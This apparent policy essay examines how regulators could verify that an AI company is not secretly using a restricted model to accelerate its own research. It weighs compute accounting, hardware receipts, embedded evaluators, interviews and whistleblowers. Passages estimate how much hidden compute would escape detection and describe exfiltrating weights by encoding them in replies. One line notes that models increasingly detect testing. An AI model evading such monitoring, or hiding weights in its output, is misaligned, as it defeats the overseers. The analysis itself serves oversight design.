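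*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar checks to both training and inference. A client re-runs recorded steps inside secure hardware, which protects the calculation from interference. The check allows for normal rounding differences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue a signed receipt for every job. A company could add up the receipts to show that the recorded jobs used its data centres' entire capacity, without revealing what each job contained.

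In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would be better still, since it can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or relying on trusted hardware. But these proofs are slow to produce. One system that Karvonen and colleagues discuss takes 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days to prove, longer than Anthropic's whole wait.

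The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Stage of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and job records | Usable now | The company keeps the job records |
| Built-in chip counters | Tested on nine types of chip | The company's software can falsify readings |
| Current sensors on chips | Tested on single chips | False alarms and cost at scale |
| Data-centre power meters | Tested in simulations for detecting training | No published test on a real facility |
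| Network taps and bandwidth limits | Prototypes | Taps must also cover internal traffic |
| Re-running sampled replies | Software available and tested on open models | Trusted machines must hold the secret model |
| Signed receipts for every job | Proposed | Requires hardware that the company cannot tamper with |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on small models | Far too slow |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The paper deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that the rules may have to cover secret military work. A national regulator dealing with a few companies would have an easier job. It could begin with chip counts, job records and re-runs, but would have to set up the trusted machines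 before a waiting period started.

### What 5,000 unexplained chips could do

Even if an inspector could measure the activity of 500,000 chips to within 1%, which is much better than power meters now allow, that could still leave up to 5,000 chips' worth of work unaccounted for. If the errors were random and independent from chip to chip, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be off by only about seven chips' worth (5,000 divided by the square root of 500,000). An error that affects every chip in the same way, such as a wrong assumption about energy per operation, doesn't cancel out.

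Published figures allow a rough estimate of how many research agents 5,000 chips could run. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Writing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Assume that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and that the chip reaches a tenth of its top speed, since it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Each chip then writes

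31.2 trillion / 200 billion = 156 tokens a second.

The 5,000 chips generate 780,000 tokens a second in total. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 15,600 agents working around the clock. A model ten times larger would cut the number to about 1,560, and reading long files would cut it further. Newer chips would raise it, since they are considerably faster than the A100.

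A research department might need far fewer agents. OpenAI's average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day equals about 1.9 agents running continuously. At that rate, 500 researchers would keep 950 agents running, which would take about 300 chips on the same assumptions, or 0.06% of the company's chips. With the larger model, the agents would need 0.6%, which is still within a 1% error.

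Compute accounting is more useful against uses that need large amounts of output, such as generating training data. In 14 days, the 5,000 chips could generate about 940 billion tokens. If the inspector reduced the error to 0.1%, the company could hide only a tenth as much. But the chips it could still hide would be enough to run all 950 research agents if the model used 100 billion parameters per token.

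### Whether a small hidden use defeats the rule

These figures support the argument that a small hidden use could escape compute accounting and still defeat the rule. The eight-chip estimate that Scher cites comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the computing power used in the original experiments for each innovation.

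A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the 36, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, an early language model. Scher puts the second limit at around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could perform in about 35 hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 needed almost no total computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them could require many chips for a short time.

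These estimates cover only pretraining, and they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and secret research inside companies. The total speed of the chips used for such experiments had also been growing by a factor of 2.14 a year. If that trend continued, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which implies a little over 200 in 2026. This is far more than eight, but 5,000 unexplained chips would be more than enough.

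The usual reply is that small experiments are not enough. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large scale. Practitioners also report that many ideas that work well in small tests disappoint in larger ones. A secret project would therefore eventually need a large cluster, which is easier to detect.

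That reply is strong for a treaty that bans the research itself but weak for an end-use restriction, because during a waiting period the company can lawfully run experiments of any size as long as the new model doesn't help. It could hide the new model's work on 300 chips and openly test the resulting ideas on 200,000. The large experiments would be easy to find, but they would not be evidence of a breach.

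How much the company would gain depends on whether research is short of ideas or of computing power to test them, and in particular on how far better thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Scher says the answer is not publicly known and that earlier work disagrees, and refers readers to Whitfill and Wu (2025) and Davidson (2025).

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and five of them lead to an improvement. If the new model chose experiments twice as well, ten would succeed, and progress would double without any extra chips. But if nobody could predict which ideas would work at scale, the model would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Secretly using the model would then help the company little, but the rule would also do little to slow development. METR tentatively found that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic,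 which suggests that hidden agents could speed up progress significantly.

Company-wide compute accounting therefore cannot show that a company has kept this kind of rule. Accounting works better if the company has to keep the restricted model on a small, separate group of machines. With 500 registered chips, a 1% error amounts to five chips, enough to run about 16 agents under the earlier assumptions. The inspector could also put a sensor on every chip and re-run a much larger share of the log. But this works only while the model stays on those machines.

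### Copied weights and undeclared sites

A network link of 100 gigabits a second can transfer one terabyte of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in 80 seconds. The inspector could have the company block large transfers from the registered machines and let out only the model's replies.

Someone could still hide pieces of the weights in those replies by subtly changing the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, if a random sample of replies were re-run, copying a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That is longer than any waiting period yet proposed, but the method would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive.

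Compute accounting also covers only the chips the inspector knows about. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. A well-known company would leave more traces than an unknown group, because the inspector could examine its chip purchases, cloud bills and payments to contractors. Even so, a few hundred chips rented in a contractor's name would be a small item in the accounts of a company with 500,000 chips.

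## People inside the company and the models it produces

Renting a few hundred chips in a contractor's name takes several people: one to sign the contract, another to copy the weights, and researchers to bring the results back into their own work. Meters can't measure the purpose of this activity and the log may omit it, but the people involved know it. An inspector can question them, place evaluators where they would notice such activity, or make it safe for someone involved to come forward. An inspector can also examine the company's next model and ask whether lawful work explains how good it is.

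### Evaluators with desks in the building

In an essay published earlier in the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that every AI company host embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the accord as an agreement by the labs to establish standards and best practices for safety. Neither Amodei nor Altman describes a legal duty to admit outsiders.

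During a waiting period, an embedded evaluator could hear in a research meeting that a persistent problem in the training code has suddenly been fixed, and ask which model fixed it. Much of what evaluators learn this way never appears in logs. Nuclear inspectors in the US do a similar job. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

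A company can mislead evaluators most easily by leaving them out of discussions. Evaluators cannot ask about a chat group they have never heard of, and two or three people cannot follow the work of several hundred researchers. Friendship can also become a problem over time, because people who share an office for years come to trust each other. A regulator could limit this by moving evaluators between companies, but the companies would then worry about their secrets reaching rivals.

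An evaluator paid by the company also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The safest arrangement is probably a levy on the companies, with the regulator choosing and paying the evaluators. Even outsiders the company doesn't pay depend on its goodwill. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's warning that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An official inspectorate would need a stricter rule, such as a ban on joining an inspected company for a year or two.

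California's AB 1 would give evaluators a legal basis. Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and generally tougher terms, and he expects it to pass in a similar form. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent safety auditors whom the state wants to place inside the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic can end its present arrangement at any time, but presumably could not end one required by law. AB 1's evaluators would have no waiting period to enforce unless SB 27 or a similar bill also passed. They could still see how staff use a new model in its first weeks, and the state would need that information to write a sensible rule.

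### Interviews and signed statements

An inspector who cannot monitor everyone can interview a random sample of employees, as long as the company does not choose the names. Suppose 20 of a company's 500 researchers secretly use a restricted model. If the inspector interviews 15 researchers, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 is about 46%. With 50 interviews it is about 88%. Those who are interviewed may lie, but if they are questioned separately, their lies have to match on details such as which model they had open last Tuesday and who asked them to use it.

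Staff can usually tell an inspector whether they gave a job to a particular model, but they are much worse at judging how much it helped. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about what the company's models could do. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

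Checking an end-use rule mostly requires factual answers, which is an advantage. The main exception is a rule based on purpose, because it depends on why people did something. A researcher who asked for a faster data loader may sincerely remember doing it for customers, even if that wasn't the reason.

Lie detectors would not add much. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, but Scher points out that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He suggests using even weak signals like these to decide where to look next.

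Signed statements take less effort than interviews. In Scher's version, five or more employees from different divisions periodically declare that no restricted research is under way or planned. He thinks this would fail against a highly competent cheat. The company could find five honest employees who know nothing about the research. For a short waiting period, there is no obvious reason to stop at five. Everyone with an account on the new model could sign a statement on day 15, confirming only what they had personally done. All 20 of the secret users would then have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and the inspector would know to interview anyone who refused.

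When staff confirm that they followed the rule, their statement should name specific acts, such as "I did not use this model to write, test or plan changes to training code." Someone who says only "I complied with the policy" can rely on their own reading of an unclear rule.

### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find a secret project. Whistleblowers suit an end-use rule because the breach happens among coworkers, some of whom may have grievances. Whistleblowers need a channel to the inspector that the company doesn't control, and some confidence that reporting won't end their careers.

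American securities law provides a model for rewarding whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with the help of their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also lets people report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, so the same percentages would give an informant at most $100,000 to $300,000. That might not tempt a researcher whose shares in the company are worth many times as much. Larger penalties or a fixed reward would help.

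California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish employees who report certain dangers or violations of the act, but it mainly protects staff whose job is to assess and manage serious safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who sees a colleague break a 14-day wait may not be covered, and if the wait is only a company promise, there may be no violation to report. A law that creates a waiting period should therefore protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a breach.

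Anonymity is hard to keep in small groups. If six people know about a hidden copy of a model, managers will have a short list of suspects as soon as an inspector asks about it. The inspector could disguise the tip by searching several teams at once.

A tip can also be wrong. A colleague rewriting the training program may be lawfully using last month's model, and a passerby might not notice the difference. People also report out of spite, and a rival could pay someone to make a false report. A tip should therefore open an inquiry, which investigators should settle by checking the access records and logs for that day.

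Fewer people may witness violations in the future. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of important frontier researchers, and expects AI models to do much or perhaps all of their work by the time any treaty takes effect. A violation that now takes 20 people might then take two people and many AI agents. The case for setting up good reporting channels is strongest now, while research still needs many people.

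### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest recent test of what outsiders can learn is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". Anthropic supplied internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

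METR also learned the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. An inspector checking a waiting period would want the same dates, which Anthropic evidently has.

The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The pace increased 1.9-fold, so the past year brought about two years of progress at the old pace. Unreleased models mattered a good deal to this result because they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued as before. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

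METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's newest models also come close to full marks on many of the benchmarks. Most, but not all, of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", and METR said it would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3.

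METR had less evidence for its estimate of how much of this came from AI. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, rightly, since the company's models were improving at only about twice the old rate. METR estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up, but this is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

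The published table of Anthropic's redactions lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as a way to avoid helping other labs. Publishing details of how to speed up AI development would undermine a rule meant to slow it. A company could show everything to a regulator and less to the public, but that would not have settled the argument in this case. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

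METR made a more pointed complaint about how Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on research speed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

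Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold.

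"Plausibly attributable" is a sensible standard for triggering extra precautions but would be a poor one for accusing a company of breaking a rule. With eleven weeks, cooperative hosts and confidential data, METR could conclude that AI probably explained most of a company-wide trend. It did not try to show that a particular model did a particular piece of work on a particular day, which an inspector would have to do to prove a breach of a waiting period. The inspector would need far more data about individual projects and far less about overall progress.

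The assessment also shows how easily a company can drop part of a voluntary check. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. SB 27 would require companies to publish a similar breakdown every month.

### Inferring a breach from a better model

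If a company's models improve faster than its known resources can explain, it may have used a forbidden model. Scher's 28 ways of verifying a ban on AI research include regular evaluations by outsiders, who would look for unexplained gains in capability. The treaty he has in mind restricts both computing power and research, so models should hardly improve at all, and any clear gain would be suspicious. Even then, he says, the evaluations could only show a need for further investigation, partly because nobody can predict well how a change in the inputs will affect a model, and partly because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

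The inference is much weaker for an end-use restriction, because the company may lawfully keep improving its models by every other means. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that a company is cheating. Say that cheats show a surprisingly large gain 60% of the time and honest companies 30% of the time. After seeing such a gain, the inspector's suspicion should rise to

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 18%.

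That is enough to justify some interviews but nowhere near enough for a fine.

Cheating during a short wait would have almost no visible effect on the pace of progress. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a company that cheats throughout a 14-day wait gains about seven days. By comparison, when METR's estimate is applied to a year of progress, its confidence interval spans more than a year of progress at the old pace.

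If staff trained a later model on text that the restricted model had written, traces of that text could remain, and they might sometimes be stronger evidence of a violation than the later model's quality. Scher cites early methods for verifying which data a developer used to train a model, and suggests checking the data for AI-written text, though the methods need more research. An inspector could make this easier by having the restricted model include a few invented facts in its replies during the wait. If the later model knew those facts, some of its training data almost certainly came from those replies. This would detect only the use of the restricted model's text as training data, and only if nobody filtered the facts out.

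### OpenAI's loss curve

The most striking candidate for an unexplained gain comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. For each token in a sample, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

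L = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be 0.69. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e<sup>L</sup>, or 4 and 2 in these examples. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

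OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

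If OpenAI had been under a rule against using its models for AI development, a bend like that would have prompted an inspection. The inspectors would have found plenty of innocent explanations.

One possible explanation for the bend is computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then had unused capacity to exploit. The account also includes human ideas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the model from that month, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened but calls it the hypothesis to beat, which seems fair. The date of the bend fits, although it would also fit a sudden improvement in OpenAI's research agents.

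Better data could have a large effect too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times more efficient, while improvements in the models themselves made it 3.7 times more efficient. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models. Gains from better data also wouldn't rule out the use of AI. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do the trial-and-error work of sorting data.

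Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and says that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use longer output. METR published the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

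Similar doubts apply to the speed-up at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread begun that year and still active, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in late 2025, and the cause may have been the same technique, arriving later. METR's confidential evidence could well settle the question, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

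Anthropic had already had to explain one unexpected gain, when Mythos Preview turned out much better than the trend had suggested. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its explanation that the identifiable gains came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible, and they confirmed that the models of the time gave them no significant help. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, though an independent inspector could have repeated the interviews.

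### Kaplan's objections to the measure

Jakub Pachocki had published the curve to argue for common limits on pretraining loss, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by releasing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

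OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. An inspector who monitored only the loss would therefore miss a company that used a forbidden model to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, one of the uses where the model might help most. Lorica also reports Anthropic's point that a company under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Those methods would affect the loss only once the company was free to use them, and by then it would be hard to tell whether people or models had found them.

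A limit on loss restricts how capable a model may become, however it was developed. This makes inspection easier because nobody has to prove that one model helped develop another. But the limit also restrains research done entirely by people.

### When the evidence arrives

People can report a breach while it is still going on. A model can reveal one only after the forbidden work has gone into it. For a 14-day wait, the earliest realistic times are roughly these:

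| Evidence | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|
| A whistleblower's report | The day of the breach |
| An embedded evaluator's observation | Within days |
| Random interviews | During the wait |
| Signed statements about the whole wait | Day 15 |
| Loss of the next large model | Months later, since outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months |
| A change in the trend across several models | Perhaps a year later |

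METR's fieldwork alone lasted 78 days, longer than the shorter of the two waits Amodei wants Congress to impose. If a researcher reports a violation on day 3, a regulator can cut off the team's access to the model that afternoon, before most of the work is done. If the regulator first suspects a violation when the successor model appears, it can still fine the company or delay the release, but the researchers will keep what they learned.

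Late evidence is still useful because people who kept quiet during the wait may talk a year later, after changing jobs or falling out with a manager. A surprising result gives the inspector a reason to call them, and their names are in the signed statements from day 15.
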